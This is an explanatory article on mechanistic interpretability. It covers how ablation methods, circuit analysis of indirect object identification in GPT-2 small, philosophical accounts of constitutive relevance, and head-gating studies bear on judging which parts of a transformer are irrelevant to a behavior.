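# Deciding Which Internal Computations Are Irrelevant When Explaining a Neural Network's Behavior

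## What is an explanation of a network's behavior, and what does it leave out?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. Someone who has the weights can compute every intermediate number exactly and still have no idea why the network gives one answer and not another. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to explain this. They look for the internal parts that produce a particular behavior, describe what each part contributes, and check the description by altering parts and watching the output. Most of this work is on transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models.

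Every explanation of this sort describes some parts of the network and omits the rest. The alternative is to write down the full trace of the computation from an input x to an output y, including every multiplication and addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is always available. It also amounts to a formal proof that the network maps x to y. But for GPT-2 small, a modest language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the trace for one short sentence would contain more than a billion multiplications, and nobody would learn anything from reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. In their account, an explanation uses regularities to describe in a few terms what the full trace records in many. The short version must also be one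 that a person can follow, since a zip file is compressed too but doesn't help anyone understand its contents.

Philosophers of science reached a similar view from biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), their definitions share the idea that a mechanism consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Under this definition, whether a part belongs to the mechanism depends on whether it is relevant to that phenomenon. So explaining a network's behavior requires judging the relevance of every part, whether or not the explanation mentions it.

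### How a transformer computes the next word

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in the form that interpretability researchers generally use. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position calculates how likely every possible next token is. It starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the first state of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Because layers can only add to the stream, a later layer can cancel an earlier layer's output only by adding its opposite.

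Each layer contains two kinds of machinery. *Attention heads* move information from earlier positions to the current one. At position i, a head computes a score s(i, j) for each position j up to and including i, by comparing a "query" derived from the vector at i with a "key" derived from the vector at j. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

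The weights are all positive and sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If it attends less to one token, it must attend more to another. Finally, the head multiplies the vector at each position j by a learned matrix, weights the results by a(i, j), and adds their sum to the stream at i.

The second kind of machinery, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward block), works on one position at a time and consists of *neurons*. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds the scaled vector to the stream.

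*Normalization* rescales the stream's vector before a layer or the output uses it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a component that makes the vector longer weakens the influence of everything else in it.

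At the end, a last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too. With RMSNorm, and in a notation close to that of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*,

logits = (1/σ) · (x + Σₗ [aₗ + mₗ]) · G · W

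where x is the token's starting vector, aₗ and mₗ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer l, σ is the normalization divisor, G a learned rescaling and W the unembedding. As long as σ stays fixed, each part of the network makes its own separate contribution to the answer. This is what makes it tempting to sort the parts into those that count and those that don't.

### Removing a component and measuring the change

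A *component* is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list options from the whole residual stream at one layer down to single neurons, and advise starting with the coarser ones. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that someone proposes as the explanation of one behavior.

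Researchers usually test whether a component matters by *ablation*, which means replacing its activation with a value that should carry no information about the input and measuring how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over a dataset, or the component's activation on another input, and the choice can change the result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often don't state which replacement, output measure, or reference set of inputs they used.

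There are two quantities one might measure after an ablation. The *total effect* is the full change in output when everything after the component is free to respond. The *direct effect* is the change that comes through the component's own write to the residual stream, with later components held at the values they had before. McGrath and colleagues define both in the notation of causal inference, where do(Z = z′) means forcing Z to the value z′:

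total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y

direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′), all other components as before) − Y

With σ also fixed, the direct effect on the logits of replacing a write to the final position's stream is the replacement vector minus the original, divided by σ and multiplied by G and W.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates the difference between direct and total effects with a small diagram in which node A influences B both directly and through C. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A normally adds 2 to B, and C subtracts 0.5 from B whenever A is active. If A is set to zero while C is held in place, B falls by 2, which is A's direct effect. If C is allowed to respond, its subtraction disappears too, so the total effect is a fall of only 1.5. The gap can be much wider. A head that acts at an early token has no direct effect on the prediction made at the last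 token, because some later head must first carry its information there, but its total effect may still be large.

### Indirect object identification

The best-studied example in the field is indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reuses the task because the right answer is a single token, the names, places and sentence templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared against an existing account of the mechanism.

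That account comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the model's performance mainly by the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases. But the average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

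The logit difference is designed to exclude those other words. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, perhaps because it detects that a name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the measure partly for this reason and partly because it is roughly linear in what components add to the stream, so partial contributions show up. However, the difference can also rise because the wrong name's logit falls. If a model currently favors the wrong name, damage that flattens its predictions will look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits individually.

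To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They took a sentence, replaced one head's contribution with its value on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change propagate only along chosen paths. (Their "direct" paths can pass through MLPs but not through other heads, which is a little broader than the definition above.) Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logit difference. They then looked for the heads that influenced those, and repeated this step back toward the input.

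GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The circuit includes 26 of them, or 18%. If each head is counted separately at each token position, the circuit includes 1.1% of the head-position pairs.

| Heads | Number | Role in the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
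| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do little until the name movers are gone, then take over part of their work |

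The algorithm finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The *name-mover heads* perform the last step. At the final token, they place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and their output raises the logit of whichever name they attend to. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name token through each head's output matrix and then the unembedding, as if the head had attended only to that name. The name was among the top five logits over 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

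They also split the signal from the S-inhibition heads into two parts, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. When they inverted each part separately, the logit difference was roughly 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when inverted. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than the name does. No reader would find this fact in a full trace of the arithmetic, even though the trace contains it.

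### How an omission can be wrong

The circuit leaves out 118 heads and doesn't describe what the MLPs do. Omitting a part as irrelevant implies a causal claim that the behavior would be much the same without it. That claim can be false even when the explanation of the remaining parts is plausible. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case where two groups studied the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that each looked valid but contradicted each other. An explanation can also predict the right outputs through the wrong steps, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish agreement with the model's behavior from agreement with its intermediate activations.

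The MLPs in GPT-2 small show how easily someone could misjudge a component as irrelevant. Wang and colleagues ablated them one layer at a time and found that the model still did well after losing any single layer except the first. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first together, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, meaning that the model now preferred "John". Someone who had dismissed each layer based on its individual test would have excluded something the task requires. Wang and colleagues instead left the MLPs running in all their tests of the circuit and left the question of their role to future work. So the 26 heads do not perform the task alone, though a diagram of heads does not make that obvious.

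Which components belong to a circuit also depends on how much performance the researcher requires. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a trade-off between circuit size and performance, and regard 80% of performance from 1% of the components as more impressive than 90% from 10%. That is a sensible way to judge a summary, but it means that the researcher has chosen to leave out some components that have an effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their 2% cutoff for backup name movers was arbitrary, though they say the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

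An explanation can leave out some components because the experiment doesn't vary what they do. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The swap can reveal components that handle the difference between the two people. It cannot reveal the ones that establish that the answer is a country, since those do the same thing in both sentences, though without them the model would be unlikely to say "Germany". Similarly, the IOI circuit explains why "Mary" is more likely than "John" but leaves out most of the processing that makes a name likely at all.

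A component's lack of effect on one set of inputs is poor evidence about its effect on others. Wang and colleagues tried passages in which the indirect object also occurs twice. Between the mention of the two friends' trip and the clause in which John hands something over, they inserted a short remark about Mary, such as that she had enjoyed her day. The logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. An extra mention of John in the same place did not hurt performance. Their account of the circuit had suggested this test, because the mechanism relies on detecting a repeated name, but it did not fully explain the result. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, a pattern absent from the sentences used to find the circuit. Which of the 118 omitted heads matter on such sentences would have to be tested separately.

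Changing the model, like changing the input, can activate components that were idle. Someone who prunes or edits a network because a circuit diagram shows certain parts to be idle also alters the conditions under which they were idle. Backup heads are the known example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup and a component that never does anything can have identical activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects in the intact model, in which case none of these measurements can distinguish them.

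## In what senses can a computation be irrelevant?

A researcher who calls a component irrelevant to a behavior could mean any of five things. The component may be *inert*, so that no change to it ever changes the behavior. It may be *constant*, with the same value on every input, so it cannot cause the network's output to differ between inputs. It may be *redundant*, because another component would perform its function if it were removed. It may be *nonspecific*, because most of the network's other behaviors need it too. Or it may be *opposing*, pushing the output away from the behavior under study. Deleting an inert component does no harm, but deleting a constant one may destroy the behavior, and deleting a redundant one leaves the network without a backup.

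### A network with four components

The five claims are easiest to separate in a network small enough to work through by hand. Each input has a correct answer s, either +1 or −1, and the network computes

A = 3s

B = 3s − A

C = 2

output = C · (A + B)

A fourth component, D, has no connections. The score is the output times s, so it is positive when the output has the right sign. In the intact network, A equals 3s, B equals 0, and the score is 6 on every input. If both answers are equally common, A averages zero, so zero and mean ablation of A are equivalent.

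| Intervention | A + B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3s | 2 | 6 |
| Remove A | 3s (B becomes 3s) | 2 | 6 |
| Remove B | 3s | 2 | 6 |
| Remove D | 3s | 2 | 6 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Set C to zero | 3s | 0 | 0 |
| Set C to its mean | 3s | 2 | 6 |

Removing A, B or D alone gives a score of 6 each time, so single removals cannot distinguish A and B from D. But A supplies the entire answer in the intact network, B supplies it when A is missing, and D never supplies anything. Resample ablation has the same problem. If A takes its value from an input with the opposite answer, A becomes −3s, B becomes 6s, and their sum is still 3s.

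Removing components in pairs distinguishes A and B from D, because the score falls when A and B are removed together but not when either is removed with D. This requires many tests, since the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Testing pairs would also miss a head with two full backups, which would show an effect only when all three heads are removed together.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes two kinds of redundancy with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, either alone would have broken it, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, though it would have broken the bottle had Suzy missed. This is *preemption*. Backup heads are an example, and so are A and B, since A's activity keeps B at zero. Mueller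 expects ordinary ablation to find the preempting component and miss the one in reserve. That holds when the reserve component makes up only part of the loss, but in the toy network B fully makes up for the loss of A, so ablation misses both.

The toy network would show overdetermination if A and B both equaled 3s and a later step capped the size of their sum at 3. Removing either one would then leave the score at 6, even though the other did not change in response. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated this in a large language model, where several causes of one effect usually add up and each makes some measurable difference.

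Mueller also suggests injecting activity into inactive components. Setting B to 3s while A is present doubles the score to 12, whereas no value of D changes the score. Injection does not reveal A's effect, however, because B cancels whatever is added to A. A's direct effect is visible when B is held at 0, because removing A then reduces the score to 0.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint removal in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already planned, neurons in a motor area of both brain hemispheres show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have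 shown.

### Necessary, sufficient, or just a handle

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual definitions. A component is necessary for a behavior if the behavior disappears without it, and sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. In the toy network, neither A nor B is necessary, but A and C together are sufficient, and so are B and C. Each pair is a circuit that produces the behavior on its own, so a researcher who finds one circuit can't conclude that the component outside it is irrelevant.

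*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one from another run. A successful patch shows that the component is enough to shift the output. People often report this as the discovery of "the" mechanism, which also implies that the behavior needs the component and that no other route exists. Whether a component is necessary also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed, because it may be necessary only when another component cannot respond to the change.

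A large effect can also mislead. Setting C to −2 reverses every answer, though C contains no information about s. Because changing C controls the output, someone could mistake it for the place where the network computes its answer. Hu and colleagues give a biological case in which the size of the effect depends on how the experimenter removes the part. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, while a permanent lesion of the same region causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. They attribute the difference to the way sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits.

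### Constant, nonspecific and opposing components

Zero ablation and mean ablation give opposite results for C, which is the evidence that C is a needed constant. Mean ablation tests whether a component's variation matters, and C doesn't vary, so only zero ablation shows that its value matters. A researcher who reports only the mean ablation can conclude that C doesn't help to distinguish one answer from the other, but not that the network could do without it. Massive activations, which are single values thousands of times larger than the typical one and nearly the same on every input, are a real example of a needed constant.

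Testing whether a component is specific to one behavior requires ablating it and measuring other behaviors too. Suppose the toy network also answered an unrelated question, with correct sign t, by computing C · 3t. Setting C to zero would ruin both answers, while removing A and B would ruin only the original one. A constant component can be specific, since only one behavior may use it, whereas a component that marks where each word begins would vary with the input but still serve almost everything a language model does. Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small depends on the first MLP layer, but the logit difference on that task cannot show whether the layer does something particular to the task or prepares text for every task.

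Adding an opposing component, E = −s, to the sum makes the score 2 · (3 − 1) = 4, and removing E raises it to 6. A researcher who looks only for components whose removal hurts performance would group E with D. The negative name movers in the indirect object circuit are real examples of opposing components. Whether they belong in the explanation depends on what the researcher wants to explain. E doesn't help explain why the toy network gets the sign right, but it is needed to explain why the score is 4.

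Positive and negative effects can cancel in an average. A component that always added 1 to the original sum would raise the score to 8 when s is +1 and lower it to 4 when s is −1. Removing it would leave the average score at exactly 6.

Inertness is the hardest of the five claims to establish, because it covers every input, every value of the component and every combination with other changes. An experiment can refute it but not prove it. We know D is inert only because we can read the equations, and no head in a transformer is cut off the way D is. When researchers call a head inert, they can at most mean that its effects stayed small over the inputs and interventions they tried.

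### Why the heart is not part of memory

Philosophers of neuroscience have argued about a similar problem for two decades. In one standard memory test, people complete a word from its first few letters. They could not do this without a beating heart, but nobody thinks the heart is part of the mechanism of memory. The heart is a *background condition*, and a good account of mechanisms should exclude it without also excluding the neurons.

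Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) introduced the term *constitutive relevance* for the relation between a phenomenon and the parts that belong to its mechanism. Under Craver's criterion, *mutual manipulability*, a part is relevant if changing the part can change the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon can change the part. If neither is possible, the part is irrelevant. The heart meets only the first condition for a memory task, because stopping the heart stops the task but starting the task is not what makes the heart beat. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) note in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that Craver therefore did not count the heart as a constituent.

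On the toy network, this criterion does better than single ablation. C is like the heart, because changing C changes the output, but switching the input from one answer to the other doesn't change C. A is the reverse, because it changes with the input but intervening on it doesn't change the output. Injecting a value into B changes the output, but B stays at 0 for both answers. Only D fails in both directions, so only D counts as irrelevant. A, B and C each pass in only one direction, which Craver's later work treats as indeterminate.

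Craver did not always require both directions to fail before ruling out a component. Blood flow in the brain rises during mental tasks, and Craver ruled out this rise as a component, arguing that preventing it would not stop anyone from doing the task. That may be right about blood flow, but the same argument would exclude A, which also changes during the task and makes no difference when removed.

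Baumgartner and Gebharter raised a more basic objection in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016). Craver had relied on the philosopher James Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention, under which testing whether X affects Y requires changing X without changing Y by any route other than through X. But a phenomenon consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change how a worm turns without also changing the activity of some of the neurons and muscles involved in the turning. Interventions on a phenomenon are therefore never ideal with respect to its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter concluded that either no part is constitutively relevant to anything, or constitutive relevance is a form of causation, which Craver had denied.

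In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied by redescribing the experiments. To intervene on a phenomenon, they argued, is to set up its starting conditions, such as a tap on a worm's head that makes the worm back up. Three experiments together then show that a neuron belongs to the mechanism:

- Blocking the neuron during a tap prevents or alters the reversal.
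- Stimulating the neuron directly produces the reversal.
- A tap that leads to a reversal also activates the neuron.

On this account, a part is constitutively relevant when it lies causally between the phenomenon's input and its output. The part's activity must be of the same kind, and in overlapping ranges, when the input causes it and when it causes the output. For example, brushing a worm's head makes a certain neuron fire faster, and extreme artificial stimulation can kill that neuron, but together these results don't show that brushing kills neurons.

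The test applies easily to a language model, with the prompt as input and the logits as output. Its matching condition explains why we learn so little from setting C to −2, since C never takes that value when the network runs. But Craver and colleagues offer the test only as a sufficient condition for relevance, and they name two kinds of part that it misses. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn, and the bicycle won't work without it, but pedaling doesn't change it. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other compensates. None of A, B and C passes the test, because C is needed but doesn't change with the input, like the bracket, and A and B can each compensate for the loss of the other, like the kidneys.

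Whether any part of the toy network passes all three experiments depends on how the researcher divides the network. If the researcher treats A and B as one component whose value is A + B, that component passes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network need not have a single true division into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

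Baumgartner and Casini restated the objection in 2025. They grant that the new test avoids impossible interventions, but argue that it no longer does what the old one was meant to do. If constituents are just the causal links between input and output, constitutive explanation is a kind of causal explanation. And a test that gives only a sufficient condition can never rule anything out. They also argue that if the bracket counts because the bicycle's motion depends on it, gravity and road friction should count too. Admitting only parts of the bicycle would exclude them, but the 2021 account had deliberately stopped defining phenomena in terms of a whole object with parts.

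They also construct a system in which all three experiments succeed even though no influence ever passes from input to output through the component. The component responds to the input under one background condition and affects the output only under others. An interpretability researcher who shows on one set of prompts that a head responds to the input, and on a different set that the output depends on the head, could likewise wrongly conclude that the head carries influence from input to output.

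Their own proposal defines a phenomenon's constituents through common causes. A part is a constituent if it belongs to a minimal set of the phenomenon's parts such that anything that changes the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set, however many further causes one considers. Each kidney belongs to such a set, so both are constituents, but the bracket is not. Even under this definition, the evidence that a part is not a constituent is that a long search failed to find such a set containing it.

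Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the 2021 reply turns constitutive relevance into ordinary causal mediation, but doesn't think this harms mechanistic research. Losing the distinction seems to matter little for neural networks, because interpretability researchers mostly want to know what lies on the causal path. The criterion's inability to rule anything out is more serious, because such a criterion can't support leaving an attention head out of a circuit.

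### Sorting heads with gates

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tried to classify every attention head in a model, including the irrelevant ones. They gave each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. They froze the model's weights and adjusted only the gates, so that the model would assign high probability to the correct text on a given task.

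A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous. The task may need the head, or the head may make no difference, in which case nothing pushed the gate down. To separate these cases, Nam and colleagues add a term to the quantity they minimize:

loss = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

Here G is the set of gates, y the correct text for prompt x, and σ⁻¹ the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that performance on the task stays the dominant term. They fit the gates first with λ = 0 to get a common starting point. From there, they fit once with a positive λ, which nudges all gates toward 1 and gives G⁺, and once with a negative λ, which nudges them toward 0 and gives G⁻. A head that the task needs stays near 1 both times and a harmful head stays near 0, while the gate of a head that makes no difference goes wherever the nudge takes it. The scores follow from this:

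| Role | Score | Expected result of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) | No change |

Gates a, b and c on the toy network's A, B and C would give a score of 6c · [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)], which is highest when c is 1 and either a or b is 1. If the fit were penalized for open gates, it would keep either A or B open and close the other, depending on where it started. One run could label A facilitating and B irrelevant, and the next could reverse the labels, but D would be irrelevant every time. Repeating the fit can therefore separate redundant components from inert ones.

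Nam and colleagues fitted gates ten times for each combination of four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and three tasks. They checked the scores by switching off heads one at a time. The probability of the correct text fell, held steady or rose, as expected from the heads' labels. At a cutoff score of 0.5, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant for syntax and 64.6% for commonsense questions, but only 39.0% for mathematics, where 52.6% were facilitating.

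Those percentages suggest that most heads have nothing to do with syntax. The repeated runs suggest otherwise. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Heads facilitating in every run | Heads facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Across the tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient circuits with little overlap, and that what a head does for a task depends on which other heads are active. Some of the spread could be noise in the fitting, since the highest of ten scores tends to be high. Still, a single run is a poor basis for calling a head irrelevant. When Nam and colleagues compared their scores with heads that patching experiments had identified,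 they used each head's highest facilitation score across 10 or 20 runs, for the same reason that Baumgartner and Casini count both kidneys.

Closing a gate completely is a zero ablation, so a needed constant like C would score as facilitating, and so would a component that every task needs. To test for specificity, Nam and colleagues fitted gates that preserve performance on one version of a task while destroying it on another. They used six simple word tasks, such as giving a country's capital, and presented each in two formats: ten examples or a written instruction. When gates were fitted on five tasks to disable learning from examples, accuracy on the sixth fell to zero with examples but in most cases stayed well above zero with instructions.

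The gates did not always separate the two formats cleanly. When the task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates meant to disable the instruction format cut its accuracy from 98% to 0% and lowered accuracy in the example format only from 98% to 92%. Gates meant to disable the example format also cut its accuracy from 98% to 0%, but they lowered accuracy in the instruction format from 98% to 21%. Evidently, at least some of the heads that those gates suppressed as specific to examples also contributed to accuracy with instructions.

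## What should replace a component when it is removed?

An experimenter who removes an attention head from a transformer must choose numbers to replace its output, because the later layers need a vector of a fixed length. That choice can determine the result. In the four-component network, setting C to zero ruined every answer, while setting it to its mean had no effect.

### The usual replacements

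Let A(x) be a component's normal activation on input x, M(x) the model's normal output, and M(x, a) the model's output when we set that activation to a. The methods differ in how they choose a. In the table, D is a dataset of inputs, X′ is a random draw from D, and π(x) is a copy of x with a few words changed.

| Ablation | Value of a | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the model can manage when the component writes nothing |
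| Mean | E[A(X′)] | Whether the component's variation across D matters |
| Resample | A(X′) | Whether it matters that the activation came from x and not from another input in D |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | Whether the component carries the detail that π changes |
| Noise | A(x) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, s²) | Whether the behavior survives random error in the activation |

Counterfactual ablation is a kind of resampling in which the experimenter picks an input that matches the original instead of a random one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call zero, mean and resample ablation *total* because the replacement does not depend on the original input. Noise and counterfactual ablation are only *partial*, because a noisy activation still resembles the original activation and an edited prompt shares most of its words with the original prompt.

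We can write a component's activation on input x as A(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is its average activation and δ(x) is the deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why it relies on zero ablation. The practical versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect from zeroing as evidence only that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

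Each method can also put later layers into states that never occur in normal use. A head's output is almost never exactly zero, so zeroing it gives later layers a residual stream unlike those in training. Zero would reasonably represent "no information" in a model trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of a network during training. But dropout also encourages redundancy, which, as Li and Janson point out, makes it harder to trace a behavior to particular parts.

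The mean can also be a value that a component rarely or never takes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted the values of single entries in the heads' outputs. Most entries had values clustered around zero, but a minority did not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. Suppose such an entry is −2 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, and a later layer uses only its square. The square is 4 on every input and stays 4 under resampling. Mean ablation sets the entry to 0, which changes the square to 0, so it would show a large effect even though the entry's variation makes no difference. To avoid such values, Pochinkov and colleagues propose *peak ablation*, which substitutes the component's most common value.

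Resampling uses only activations that the model produces, but it combines them with activations from a different input. For example, one head may indicate "Alice" while its neighbors still indicate "Mary". Li and Janson argue that nearly every ablation inside a network has this problem, since the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value.

The right amount of noise is hard to choose, because a little leaves most of the information in place and a lot produces vectors that correspond to no real token. Experimenters often add the noise to the token embeddings at the input and let it spread to the components. Causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, adds noise to the embeddings of the words that name the fact's subject. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

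Even setting a head to zero can go wrong if the code applies the zero in the wrong place. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix, which mixes them together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct version, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

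### A mean over which inputs?

Mean and resample ablation both require the experimenter to choose a dataset D. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information about sentence structure and the information that a name comes next, but removes the information about which name is correct. Averaging over ordinary web pages is also called "mean ablation", but it would remove the information that a name comes next as well, so on this task it would behave much more like zero ablation.

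The size of D also matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the indirect object circuit scored steadily better as they averaged over more sentences. The original test used about seven per template. This is probably because an average over a few sentences still favors the particular names in them, which pushes the model toward specific wrong answers.

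Averages can also leak information about the input. Activations differ by token position, so researchers usually compute a separate mean for each position. If one prompt in D is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by averaging together all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

The damage from resampling depends on how closely the two inputs match word for word. Li and Janson compared indirect object identification with a task in which GPT-2 small must finish a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The year task has a single template, so a random second prompt differs only in the year and the noun, and resampling does relatively little damage. It does much more damage in indirect object identification, which has many templates, because a random second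 prompt may differ at nearly every position.

Counterfactual prompts solve the alignment problem, but often nobody can write a suitable one. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one place, so those words' activations would each replace one that belongs to a different word.

### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson approach the choice by asking how well the model could have performed on a task without the component. Their answer, *optimal ablation*, replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least harm on average:

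a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

importance = E[L(M(X, a*), M(X))]

X is a random input from the task, and L is the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered predictions are from the original ones and is zero when they match. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean activation and improve it by gradient descent. If the rest of the network were linear in the component's activation and L were squared distance, a* would be the mean.

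No total ablation can produce a lower expected loss than replacing the component with the constant that minimizes that loss. Resampling, for example, replaces the component with a randomly drawn constant, so its expected loss is an average over the losses of many constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

Li and Janson use this result to separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat x as a different input or may contradict what the other components indicate. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs with opposite labels and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, the sensible output would be 50% for each label, a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If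 an experimenter instead replaces the component's activation with the one from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with complete certainty, and the loss is infinite. Both cases remove the information about the true input, so the loss beyond 0.69 is due to spoofing.

One study tested the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately. It used counterfactual ablation as a reference because swapping in random names keeps nearly all of the sentence intact.

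| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The average losses under zero, resample and mean ablation are fairly close together, but for the median component they are about three to nine times the optimal loss. Li and Janson attribute most of the loss under these methods to spoofing. The methods also rank components differently, so a researcher who keeps the top few could keep different ones depending on the method. Zero ablation agrees least with the counterfactual ranking.

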